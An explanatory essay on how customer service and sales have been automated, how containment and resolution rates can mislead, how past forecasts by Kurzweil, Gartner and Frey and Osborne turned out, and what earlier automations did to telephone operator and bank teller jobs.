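# Automated Salespeople and Customer Service: What Was Predicted and What Happened to Transactions, Service Quality and Jobs

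## How customer interactions are automated and how job losses are measured

Customer service automation is the use of machines and software to take orders and payments, answer questions, handle complaints and sell, in place of employees. It includes supermarket self-checkouts, recorded phone menus, and programs that hold a conversation with a customer and then issue a refund. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would soon conduct most transactions with a simulated person. Later forecasters expected software to do most selling and customer support.

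Checking these forecasts requires separate measures of how much work moved to machines, the quality of the service and the number of jobs. A company can hand most of its calls to software and keep most of its staff. It can also cut staff while customers get worse answers, or stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

### Four arrangements

In self-service, customers take over some of the work that employees used to do and are not paid for it. Online account pages, cash machines and self-checkout all work this way. *AI and jobs*, a review of the research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives self-checkout as an example of a machine that easily substitutes for workers.

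In a second arrangement, a support employee still answers the customer, and software advises the employee. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes a system that gives the employee step-by-step guidance for each case, with up to 15 passages quoted from the company's articles. A separate script rejects any passage that does not match its source word for word. As many customers reach a human as before, so any saving must come from shorter conversations, fewer mistakes or less training.

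Software can also answer customers on its own and pass on the hard cases. In *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) model this as a gatekeeper system, in which a chatbot or a cheaper employee tries first and a more expensive expert handles what is left. In a "warm" transfer, the first party explains the problem to the expert, while in a "cold" one the customer has to explain it again. The customers they surveyed preferred warm transfers even if they had to wait longer, but chatbots typically cannot provide them. A simulated salesperson is a variant of this arrangement in which the software talks with a customer to sell something.

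Systems that conduct chats by themselves can be hard to distinguish from the advisory kind. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2024 test in which the Chinese company Alibaba had a system conduct service chats by itself but assigned a human supervisor to each one. Less than 10% of all chats were standardized enough to qualify for the test.

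Finally, software can act for the buyer. An AI agent is software built on a language model that can take actions, such as placing an order. A shopping agent is an AI agent that finds products for a customer and sometimes pays for them. It saves the shopper work, but it reduces the work of sales staff only if the shopper would otherwise have asked them for help.

### From phone menus to language models

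Telephone menus date back to at least 1964, when IBM began selling equipment that let callers query a mainframe computer from a touch-tone keypad. The principle has changed little since. A recording offers options, the caller presses a key or speaks a word, and the system moves to the next branch of a decision tree. At the end of the branch, it reads out stored information, carries out a simple request or transfers the call to a department. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this rigidity has a purpose, because a fixed tree takes every caller through the required steps in the required order. However, the tree has no branch for a problem the designer did not foresee.

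Scripted chatbots use the same tree in typed form. Higgins, Widdows and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, describe how people build them at companies such as their own, LivePerson. The builder, usually a customer service specialist and not a programmer, specifies a series of steps, the inputs a customer may give at each, and the action that follows. If the script offers "1" for English and "2" for Spanish and the customer types anything else, the chatbot can do little except ask again. Other scripts look for keywords, which helps only if the customer uses them. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, raised the problem that a bank customer may describe a disputed charge clearly and still not trigger the dispute process.

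A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can interpret requests phrased in customers' own words and compose replies that nobody wrote in advance. By itself, it has no access to a customer's order or the current refund rules, and it may make them up. Companies therefore connect it to a search over company documents, which gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. They also give it "tools", which it uses by writing a structured request, such as an order lookup, that ordinary software executes before returning the result.

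*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test for such systems, includes a case in which a customer has an urgent billing problem that the company's documents do not resolve. The system must fetch the customer's record, classify the issue, search the documents, open a case for a human team, and tell the customer the case number. If it cannot verify the account, or the customer wants a credit that the rules do not support, it must refuse without changing any record. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which the model may interpret the request and ask questions, while fixed rules determine what data it can access, how many clarifying questions it may ask, and when a human takes over.

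The decision tree still guides the conversation, but out of the customer's sight. To test how much it matters, Balaji and colleagues wrote support procedures as flow charts, simulated 703 conversations, and scored whether the model made the right requests in the right order with the right values. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date, scored 0.56 out of 1 when given the whole procedure in a single instruction, and 0.72 when a controlling program gave it one step at a time. Among other errors, a model used a sample value from a tool's description instead of the customer's figure. Current models are much stronger and would presumably score higher, but the companies that deploy them still have the same reason to want control over the order of steps.

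### Containment, resolution and repeat contact

Companies most readily quote the containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), a paper on chatbot design, treats it as the standard business measure of a chatbot's performance. The measure is appealing because phone and chat systems log every transfer automatically, and each contact without a transfer has an obvious money value. Higgins and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Forrester that a containment rate of only 25% would save one organization more than $13 million over three years.

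The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved. It is harder to measure because often only the customer knows whether it was. Companies survey customers, have staff read transcripts, or assume the problem was solved if the customer doesn't contact them again. A stricter measure is first-contact resolution, which Microsoft (2026) defines as a full solution with no callback, transfer or follow-up. Microsoft puts the industry average at 70–75%, so human support also often fails to solve the problem at first contact.

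When customers don't say whether their problem was solved, companies can use the repeat-contact rate, the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set time. Wang and colleagues used seven days at Alibaba and found that 43% of chats led to another contact. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also on Alibaba, gives one rate for the first ten minutes and another for the period from ten minutes to three days. Because the set time varies so much, rates from different companies are hardly comparable, though a before-and-after comparison within one company can be informative. The measure also misses customers who give up and never contact the company again.

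A high containment rate can be misleading because it includes customers who gave up. If 80 of 100 customers never reach a human, but 20 of those 80 leave in frustration, containment is 80% even though the software solved the problems of only 60. A company could also raise its containment rate by making its phone number harder to find. Complaints to the CFPB describe customers stuck in what the agency calls "doom loops". One customer could not get past a virtual assistant on the day a credit card payment was due and expected a late fee, and that conversation would count as contained if the customer never reached a human.

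The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, offers a survey only to callers who speak to an employee. Of those who responded, 87% said that the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Nobody has a comparable figure for callers who deal only with the automated system. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month on the SSA's national phone line in the year to September 2025, up from about 300,000 a month the year before, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

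Even the size of that increase is somewhat uncertain, because the agency discovered it had been counting automated responses instead of calls. It corrected the method in April 2025. By September, automated self-service was handling 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, according to agency data cited by AARP, an organization for older Americans. That number is well below the yearly average, although total call volume was also unusually high early in the year.

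Better studies report several measures together. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) replaced a scripted bot at T-Tech with a language model that reads company documents and customer records. They compared the two in a field experiment, a study in a working business that assigns the technology at random. Containment, the share of chats that end without reaching a human agent, rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and expert reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new system's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. The extra contained chats were therefore unlikely to be mostly customers giving up. Still, more than a quarter of customers came back within two days, and the test lasted only eight days and covered only a refer-a-friend program.

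### Why automating 60% of contacts does not remove 60% of jobs

Even when software actually resolves a customer contact, it may save little labor, because the contacts it can resolve tend to be the short ones. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate why.

Suppose 60% of a company's contacts are simple and take a support agent 4 minutes each, while the other 40% are hard and take 10. The average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 minutes of labor per contact. If software handles every simple contact without an agent, the hard ones still require 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 minutes of labor, averaged over all contacts. Automating 60% of contacts therefore saves 37.5% of the labor.

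If one in ten contained contacts then comes back to a human, and each takes 10 minutes because the customer is now annoyed and the problem was evidently not simple, this adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6 minutes and the saving falls to 28%. If instant help at any hour also leads customers to ask for it more often, and volume rises by 15% with the same mix of questions, the saving falls to 17%. The last column of the table gives the result in full-time equivalents, each of which is the amount of work that one full-time employee does.

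| Assumption, each added to the one above | Minutes of labor per original contact | Labor saved | Full-time equivalents needed, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 6.4 | 0% | 100 |
| Software contains all simple contacts | 4.0 | 37.5% | 62.5 |
| One contained contact in ten returns for 10 minutes | 4.6 | 28% | 72 |
| Volume rises by 15% | 5.3 | 17% | 83 |

With these assumptions, a 39% rise in volume would eliminate the saving. The calculation also leaves out new work, such as that of the editors and developers T-Tech needed to fill gaps in its documents and the trained assessors who still monitor the answers.

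Real data show the same pattern in a milder form. At T-Tech, the share of conversations that reached a human fell from 36.7% to 19.2%, a drop of almost half, but the time support agents spent per customer fell by only 30.4%. If the number of conversations per customer stayed about the same, those that still reached a human took about a third longer on average than before.

*Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?* (Kumar and Telang, 2012) found that customers of a US health insurer made 14% more telephone calls as a result of using its website, where they could look up their policies and claims. Calls about information that was clear and easy to find online fell by 29%, but ambiguous information prompted many new questions. A language model might do better than a web page, since it can explain a confusing entry as well as display it.

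In numerical examples from their model, Dada and colleagues find that adding a chatbot does not necessarily reduce staffing, because the company may be better off using the savings to give better service to the customers its employees still handle. The model firm weighs service quality against wages, and a real firm under pressure to cut costs may choose differently.

### Job losses without layoffs

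If the company in the example chose to reduce its support agents from 100 to 83, economists would call the result displacement, a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because machines do its tasks. Displacement can happen without dismissals. If 30 agents a year quit and the company replaces none of them, it reaches 83 in about seven months. Such turnover is plausible in this line of work, since the Alibaba workers Wang and colleagues studied had been there for 12.5 months on average.

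Current staff keep their jobs under this kind of attrition, but a hiring freeze affects people who would otherwise have been hired, and layoff announcements don't count them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report evidence that US companies adopting AI reduced their hiring of employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while studies in Denmark found effects smaller than 1%. Neither figure is specific to customer service.

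Many companies outsource all their customer support, often to firms in India or the Philippines. They pay for a number of "seats", each a staffed workplace. When software takes over some of the customer contacts, the client can order fewer seats when it renews the contract. The jobs then disappear from the outsourcing firm's payroll, while the client's own headcount stays the same. Surveys of companies' own headcount, such as one by the research firm Gartner, may miss these losses.

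Moving work to other countries distorts the count in the opposite direction. If a US company closes a call center in Ohio and opens one in Manila, American employment in the occupation falls although no work was automated. National statistics alone cannot separate offshoring from automation, and a company can do both, using software for simple contacts and lower-paid employees abroad for the rest.

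Automation may reduce the amount of work available to gig workers rather than the number of workers. Alibaba's support agents are independent and earn their base pay by the chat, so a system that took over some of their chats would normally lower their income without reducing their number. During the experiment, the company avoided this by also paying them for the chats the software handled.

A job loss through any of these channels does not by itself show what caused it. The Social Security Administration had about 4,700 employees available for its national phone line in October 2024 and 13% fewer by the following June, in the same year that automated calls multiplied. But the agency was also going through a general restructuring, with voluntary departures, early retirements and reassignments, and the auditors do not attribute the decline to automation. The line evidently still needed workers.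 In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the phones, and the average wait that month fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5.

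## Ray Kurzweil's simulated salesperson and other dated forecasts

In October 1995 Blake Harris wrote in the magazine *Government Technology* that a "virtual salesperson" would soon be calling businesses and homes over the internet. The passage is in Elon University's database of early internet predictions. Harris thought this much was predictable because people tend to use a new technology first to do familiar tasks more cheaply and easily. Such callers now exist, but Harris gave no date or share of sales, so little else about the forecast can be checked.

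Four years later, Kurzweil added dates and quantities to a similar idea in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book has one chapter each on 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, all written in the present tense.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil forecast that in 2009 people would conduct at least half of all transactions online. In most routine business transactions, such as purchases and reservations, they would deal with a "virtual personality", often one with an animated face. Software assistants that understood continuous speech, answered questions and solved problems would be a primary way of using information services. He expected high demand for people who could design the assistants' personalities, and imagined a poll in which one of the two most popular assistants was Maggie, supposedly a waitress in a Harvard Square café.

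Kurzweil went further in his forecast for 2019, in which "the vast majority of transactions include a simulated person". It would be a realistic animated figure that could hold a spoken conversation and understand natural language well. He also expected people to routinely wear glasses or contact lenses that project images onto the retina, so a simulated person could seem to be standing in the room.

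He added that often no human would take part, because the buyer's automated assistant would deal directly with other automated personalities. The programs would exchange structured data instead of using natural language. The law would still require a responsible human behind each transaction, even if a machine had initiated it. Such assistants are now called shopping agents, and companies began to offer them widely in about 2025.

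Kurzweil made no forecast about sales jobs in these passages. He expected rapid economic growth to continue until 2019, and most working adults to spend more than half their time learning new skills. His claim was about how people would buy things, so the number of salespeople would neither confirm nor refute it.

### Kurzweil's own grades

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his own forecasts for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, putting 86% in the top two grades.

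Kurzweil called a forecast "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true, which he thought close enough because he had made his forecasts by decade. For example, he had forecast that most purchases of books, music, videos and games would involve no physical object. He conceded that this was "not quite realized in 2009" but considered it largely true a year later. Part of his evidence was that Amazon was selling twice as many e-books as hardcovers, a comparison that leaves out paperbacks.

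Kurzweil marked as correct the forecast that half of all transactions would be online, using evidence from finance rather than shopping. He wrote that virtually all banking, stock, bond and commodity transactions had some online component, and estimated that currency markets alone were turning over at least $6.4 trillion a day. That estimate was too high. The Bank for International Settlements, which surveys these markets every three years, found about $4.0 trillion a day in April 2010. The error doesn't affect his argument, because either figure is far larger than all retail spending. He also pointed out that trading programs split large orders into many tiny ones, which increases the number of transactions.

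He was stricter about the assistants and rated that forecast "partially correct". Speech recognition, language understanding, problem solving and animated characters all existed, but nobody had fully combined them in one product. The closest he could find was Siri, a phone app that could make dinner reservations, which came out in February 2010, just after the forecast was due.

### What the volunteers found

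Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, was dissatisfied with the existing scores and recruited volunteers to produce new ones. He split the 2009 chapter into 172 predictions, which the volunteers graded on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. He published the results in 2013 as *Assessing Kurzweil*.

Nine people volunteered directly, and one of them graded every prediction. Of all their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded more harshly, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

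Some of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from how generously people read the forecasts. Kurzweil forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned music players to their shirts. A volunteer could reasonably read "embedded" more strictly. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, also criticized his scoring in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

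In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts, with 34 volunteers giving 3,078 grades to 105 statements. In the instructions, included in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he asked them to judge each statement as of 2019 and ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had just moved much of the world's teaching and many of its meetings online. About half of the grades were "false", about 15% were "weakly false", and only about a quarter were true or weakly true. The volunteers unanimously rejected five statements, all about realistic virtual presence or touch, the technology Kurzweil expected to make simulated people convincing.

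These percentages measure forecasting skill poorly. Volunteers had instructions to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, with "people will breathe oxygen" as an example of a true one. One of the best-rated forecasts for 2019 was that a human underclass would still exist. A forecaster who made more safe predictions would have scored better without knowing any more about the future. The overall scores also don't show whether the forecasts about transactions came true.

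### What counts as a transaction

Most readers would probably take "half of all transactions" to include shopping, and by that standard the forecast failed badly. Online sales made up 0.6% of US retail sales in late 1999, roughly 4% in 2009 and 11% in 2019, according to government figures in *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

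Online sales are still far below half of US retail sales. In the second quarter of 2026, they made up $340.2 billion of the $1,986.5 billion total, or 17.1% after seasonal adjustment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). For the third quarter, PYMNTS reported a share of nearly 18% in *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Online sales grew 12.2% in the year to the second quarter, while total retail sales grew 6.7%. If both rates continued, which is a big assumption, online sales would reach half of the total in about 2047.

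The retail figures leave out travel bookings, event tickets and financial services, which moved online early and include the reservations Kurzweil mentioned. They also measure dollars, and a count of purchases would presumably give a lower online share, since people buy so many coffees and snacks in person. FRED defines an online sale by how the buyer places the order or agrees on the terms, so a sale still counts as online if the customer orders on a website and pays in the shop.

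Including finance reverses the verdict. US retail sales come to about $22 billion a day, and Kurzweil's estimate for currency trading was almost 300 times as large. A total that includes both consists almost entirely of currency trading, so the verdict would be the same even if shoppers bought everything in person. Kurzweil's reading fits his wording, but it turns a forecast that seemed to be about everyday life into one about financial markets, which were already becoming electronic in the 1990s.

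### What counts as a simulated person

The forecast for 2019 is harder to defend. If a simulated person needs a realistic animated body and a voice, as in the book, almost no transactions included one in 2019. People who shopped online mostly served themselves by clicking through pages of products and pressing a button, with no simulated salesperson involved.

A looser definition would drop the animation and accept any software that talks. Siri and similar assistants were common by 2019, although people used them much more for music, timers and simple questions than for buying things. When Armstrong graded a sample of the 2009 predictions himself, he rated the forecast of talking assistants "weakly true" because he considered Siri close enough. Another reader who graded the same sample called the forecast false, because anyone phoning a business was still likely to reach a human, a recording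 or a menu. A third reader argued that phone menus with voice recognition should count too. Armstrong disagreed because those systems recognize only a few fixed responses and do not understand natural language.

If phone menus counted, cash machines and website checkouts arguably would too, and the forecast would be roughly true. It would also be much less informative, because banks and phone companies were already using such systems when Kurzweil wrote the book.

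Counting currency trades makes the 2009 forecast true but leaves the 2019 one false. Trading programs exchange structured data with one another without human involvement, much as Kurzweil's automated assistants were supposed to. But they have no personality, and nobody would describe them as people.

As of 2026, software can hold a fluent spoken conversation and animate a realistic face, so Kurzweil's forecast of the technology was perhaps five or six years early. The use he expected has developed far less than the technology. One likely reason is that customers who already know what to buy have little need for a conversation, and a web page is faster.

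### Gartner's 85%

Forecasts from the customer service industry tend to be shorter and easier to quote, and they change as people repeat them. At a 2011 conference on customer management, the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2020 customers would manage 85% of their relationship with a company without interacting with a human. Companies selling chatbots repeated this for years, often as a forecast that software would handle 85% of customer *interactions* without a human agent. In some versions, the software was a chatbot or AI.

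These claims are quite different. In the original, the customer manages the relationship, which could include reading reviews, comparing prices, ordering from a website and checking a delivery. Most of that is self-service and needs no AI. In the later versions, software answers people who would otherwise have talked to a support agent.

The original forecast can't be scored because a customer's relationship with a company has no unit of measurement. If every visit to a company's website counts, many companies had probably passed 85% before Gartner made the forecast. If only questions and complaints count, 85% was far too high. Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that self-service fully resolved only 14% of their service issues, and only 36% of the issues they considered very simple.

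A later Gartner estimate also contradicts the popular chatbot version of its forecast. In August 2022, two years after the 85% was due, Gartner estimated that AI was automating about 1.6% of the interactions that contact center agents would otherwise handle. Gartner did not quite contradict itself, because the two numbers measure different things, but anyone who had planned a call center around the chatbot version would have been wrong by a factor of about 50.

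### Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. The probability was 99% for telemarketers, 97% for cashiers, 92% for retail salespersons and 55% for customer service representatives, the official US category for support agents. It was less than 1% for sales engineers, who sell complicated technical products.

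To produce these numbers, Frey and Osborne met with a group of machine learning researchers and labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then took nine characteristics of each occupation from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. These covered skills they considered hard to automate, such as persuasion, negotiation, originality and finger dexterity. They fitted a statistical model to relate the nine characteristics to the 70 labels, and applied it to all 702 occupations.

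The model gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar characteristics. Telemarketing and cashier work involve talking to people, but Frey and Osborne argued that they do not necessarily require much social intelligence, so both scored high. The 55% for support agents is close to even odds, meaning the model did not clearly place them in either group. People often misread such figures as the share of jobs that would disappear.

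Frey and Osborne rated the technical feasibility of automating jobs over an unspecified period of "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs computers would actually replace. Whether an employer replaces anyone also depends on wages, the price of the machines, regulation, and whether customers tolerate the result. Supermarkets had self-checkouts well before 2013, for example, but the US still had more than 3 million cashiers in 2024.

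Another objection is that occupations are too broad a unit for estimating the risk of automation. People with the same job title do different things, and a job may include a few tasks that a machine can't do even if it can do the rest. In a 2016 study for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on individual workers' tasks. They classed 9% of jobs across 21 countries as highly automatable, whereas Frey and Osborne had put 47% of US employment in occupations at high risk of automation.

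The ranking also reflects what researchers in 2013 thought computers could do. They could reasonably assume that a scripted sales call was much easier to automate than an unpredictable complaint. Language models can handle both, which has narrowed the difference, so I would give little weight today to the gap between 99% and 55%.

### Forecasts due in 2026 or later

In August 2022, Gartner forecast that in 2026 AI would automate one in ten agent interactions, up from 1.6%, and reduce the labor costs of contact centers by $80 billion. There seems to be no worldwide count of automated interactions to check the first figure against, but it is plausible because many companies have since deployed language models for customer service.

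The $80 billion is harder to believe. Gartner put the number of contact center agents worldwide at about 17 million. If automating a tenth of their work saves $80 billion, all their work must cost $800 billion, or about $47,000 per agent. That would be reasonable in the US but is several times what agents typically earn in India or the Philippines, where many of them work. Gartner also counted savings from partly automated calls, such as those where software collects a customer's name and policy number before an agent picks up. Those savings would have to be large to make up the difference.

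In 2023 Gartner forecast that "machine customers" would make 20% of inbound customer service contacts by 2026. A machine customer is software or a device that acts for a person, such as an assistant that contacts a company to cancel a subscription. With less than a month to go, the forecast has probably failed. Assistants that can do this for ordinary consumers have been widely available for only a year or two, and reaching 20% would require a large share of customers to use them routinely. But there seems to be no public count, and companies often can't tell whether a message came from a person or from their software. The share could also be closer to 20% if Gartner counted automatic alerts from printers and other connected devices.

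In March 2025, Gartner forecast that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help, reducing operating costs by 30%. It is realistic to expect a smaller percentage for costs, since common issues tend to be quick to resolve. But "common" is vague, and a company that defined it as whatever its software already handles would easily reach 80%. Gartner has also forecast that some companies will rehire service staff after cutting them.

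Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a much stronger claim at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025. He expected some categories of jobs to be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as his example. He named no year, and his company sells the technology that would replace the workers. But unlike most of the other forecasts here, his is clearly about jobs, so it will be hard to defend if large numbers of people still work as support agents in the 2030s.

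| Forecast | Due | Outcome as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: at least half of all transactions are online | 2009 | Correct if currency trading counts; for US retail sales the share was roughly 4%, and is now nearly 18% |
| Kurzweil: most routine purchases and reservations are with a virtual personality | 2009 | Wrong; Siri appeared in 2010 and could do a little of this |
| Kurzweil: the vast majority of transactions include a simulated person | 2019 | Wrong, unless phone menus and website checkouts count as people |
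| Kurzweil: buyers' assistants often deal directly with other software | 2019 | Wrong for shopping in 2019; shopping agents became widely available in about 2025 |
| Gartner: customers manage 85% of the relationship without a human | 2020 | Impossible to score as worded; wrong for customer support |
| Frey and Osborne: computers could do the work of telemarketers (99%), cashiers (97%), retail salespersons (92%) and customer service representatives (55%) | About 2023 to 2033 | A rating of feasibility, not a forecast of employment; more than 3 million US cashiers remained in 2024 |
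| Gartner: AI automates one in ten agent interactions and saves $80 billion in labor | 2026 | The first part is plausible, the second doubtful; no worldwide count |
| Gartner: machine customers make 20% of inbound contacts | 2026 | Probably wrong; no public count |
| Gartner: AI agents resolve 80% of common service issues | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Altman: customer support jobs are "totally, totally gone" | No date | Has not happened |

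## Telephone operators and bank tellers: two earlier automations of service work

Frey and Osborne estimated whether computers could do a job, but not how many jobs employers would then cut. Two older automations of service work had very different effects on employment. When American telephone companies introduced dial telephones, most of the jobs for young operators in a city disappeared almost at once. The number of bank tellers held up for more than thirty years after banks installed cash machines, then fell sharply.

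### How the dial replaced the operator

In the early 1900s, Americans made telephone calls through an operator, who plugged a wire into the right jack on a switchboard. Operators' work grew faster than the number of subscribers because each new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so the hundredth added 99 possible connections. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer by the early 1920s, and about half its employees were operators. Nearly all the operators were white, American-born women, and most were 25 or younger.

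Dial telephones were an early form of self-service because callers connected their own calls. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the telephone exchange to complete the circuit. In 1917 AT&T expected the equipment to reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. The company still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

Inventors built automatic exchanges in the early 1890s, but AT&T began converting only in the late 1910s and finished in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay partly to the many other company activities that depended on call switching. AT&T first had to adapt those activities and the machines to each other, and even then the machines were profitable only in larger markets.

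### Comparing cities before and after the dial

James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross also used the slow rollout to measure what automation did to jobs. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the switch took minutes, and in cities of up to 100,000 people it usually covered everyone at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial service in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939, so for 14 years it gives a rough idea of what would have happened in Lawrence without the switch.

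*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) includes Lawrence among the 261 such cities, out of 2,845, that switched by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates of the switches in AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and took employment data from the censuses of 1910 to 1940. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in similar-sized cities that did not switch from the change over the same years in a city that did. If the share of young women with jobs rose by three points in both, the estimated effect is zero, regardless of national trends.

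The comparison would be misleading if AT&T had picked cities where jobs for women were already growing faster. The company did favor larger cities, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population. They found no sign that employment rates had been diverging before the switch, and adjusting for the expected growth of local industries did not change the results.

After a city switched to dial service, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The drop was immediate and permanent, and it amounted to nearly 2% of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in the area. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so many more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the dial may have closed off an entry-level job for 10% to 15% of the women in the most affected age groups.

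Most of the collapse in entry-level hiring does not show in national employment totals. The US had about 140,000 operators in 1920, 205,000 in 1930 and 194,000 in 1940, when 60% of AT&T's telephones had dials. Places without dials still needed operators, and hotels, hospitals and other large organizations hired more of them for their own switchboards. But young, white, American-born women fell from 68.5% of telephone company operators in 1920 to 27.8% in 1940.

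### What happened to the operators and the women who came after them

Individual operators were hard to trace because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees from FamilySearch, a genealogy website where descendants had linked many women's records. They followed more than 27,000 operators for ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

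Most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway. The change to dial service made them 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone company operators, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 lost the most, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women of all ages who still worked, the share who had moved to a lower-paying occupation was about 10 points higher because of the change. This comparison uses each occupation's typical earnings, so it misses women who took a pay cut without changing occupation.

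A 1933 government survey covered 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, which leaves about a third without a job. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

Younger women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate changed by only 0.03 percentage points. Among those who worked, the share employed as telephone operators fell by 1.51 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.52. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less, and the youngest women were the most likely to work in restaurants.

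The estimate of almost no change in employment has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points in either direction. The number of operator jobs lost was equal to 0.66% of the number of young women, working or not. The data therefore cannot quite rule out that employment fell by as much as the number of operator jobs lost, although the best estimate is that it did not fall.

Telephone companies usually raised their rates after switching to dialing, citing the cost of the new equipment, so cheaper service does not explain the recovery. Dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year, so faster calls don't explain it either. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear drop in wages, although they could not rule out a 10% drop. They found no sign that the young women had pushed other groups out of jobs.

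They conclude that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take patient notes. They reached this explanation partly by ruling out others, and employers did not respond this way everywhere. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment among young women fell after the switch.

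### Why cash machines did not reduce teller jobs at first

US banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them faster from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of the teller's most common tasks, handing out cash and taking deposits. Yet the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*. Much of that growth may have come before the machines were common, but the number of tellers working full time still rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, which excludes part-time workers.

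The best-known explanation, from the economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), is that cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more branches. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers at an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The tellers' remaining work also became more valuable to the banks. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them profitable services.

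Bessen's figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell 7% between 1988 and 2004, with 13 × 1.43 = 18.6 tellers in 2004 for every 20 in 1988. The number of urban branches would have had to grow by 54%, rather than 43%, to keep teller employment level. New branches made up for most of the lost jobs in cities, but the national growth must have come partly from other places or other years.

Banks also opened branches for reasons other than cash machines. *ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, an essay discussed on Hacker News, points to a wave of deregulation that allowed banks to have more branches. Some of the new branches would probably have opened without cash machines, but Bessen's figures include no case like Lowell that would show how many.

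### What mobile banking changed

In 2010 the US had 560,000 tellers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 567,300 in 2020. But the number had fallen to 502,700 by 2016. The bureau then forecast a drop to 460,900 by 2026, but its latest count, for 2025, was 339,200, which is 39% fewer than in 2010.

The bureau now forecasts 294,500 tellers in 2035, a decline of about 1.4% a year. Between 2016 and 2025, the number fell by more than 4% a year. Both earlier forecasts were too high, so this one may be too.

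Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit them, for example by letting people deposit a check by photographing it at home. The bureau explains the decline in teller jobs similarly. Bank branches once drove the growth in these jobs, but the number of branches is now falling as customers move online. The bureau also expects video kiosks and better cash machines to reduce the number of tellers per branch.

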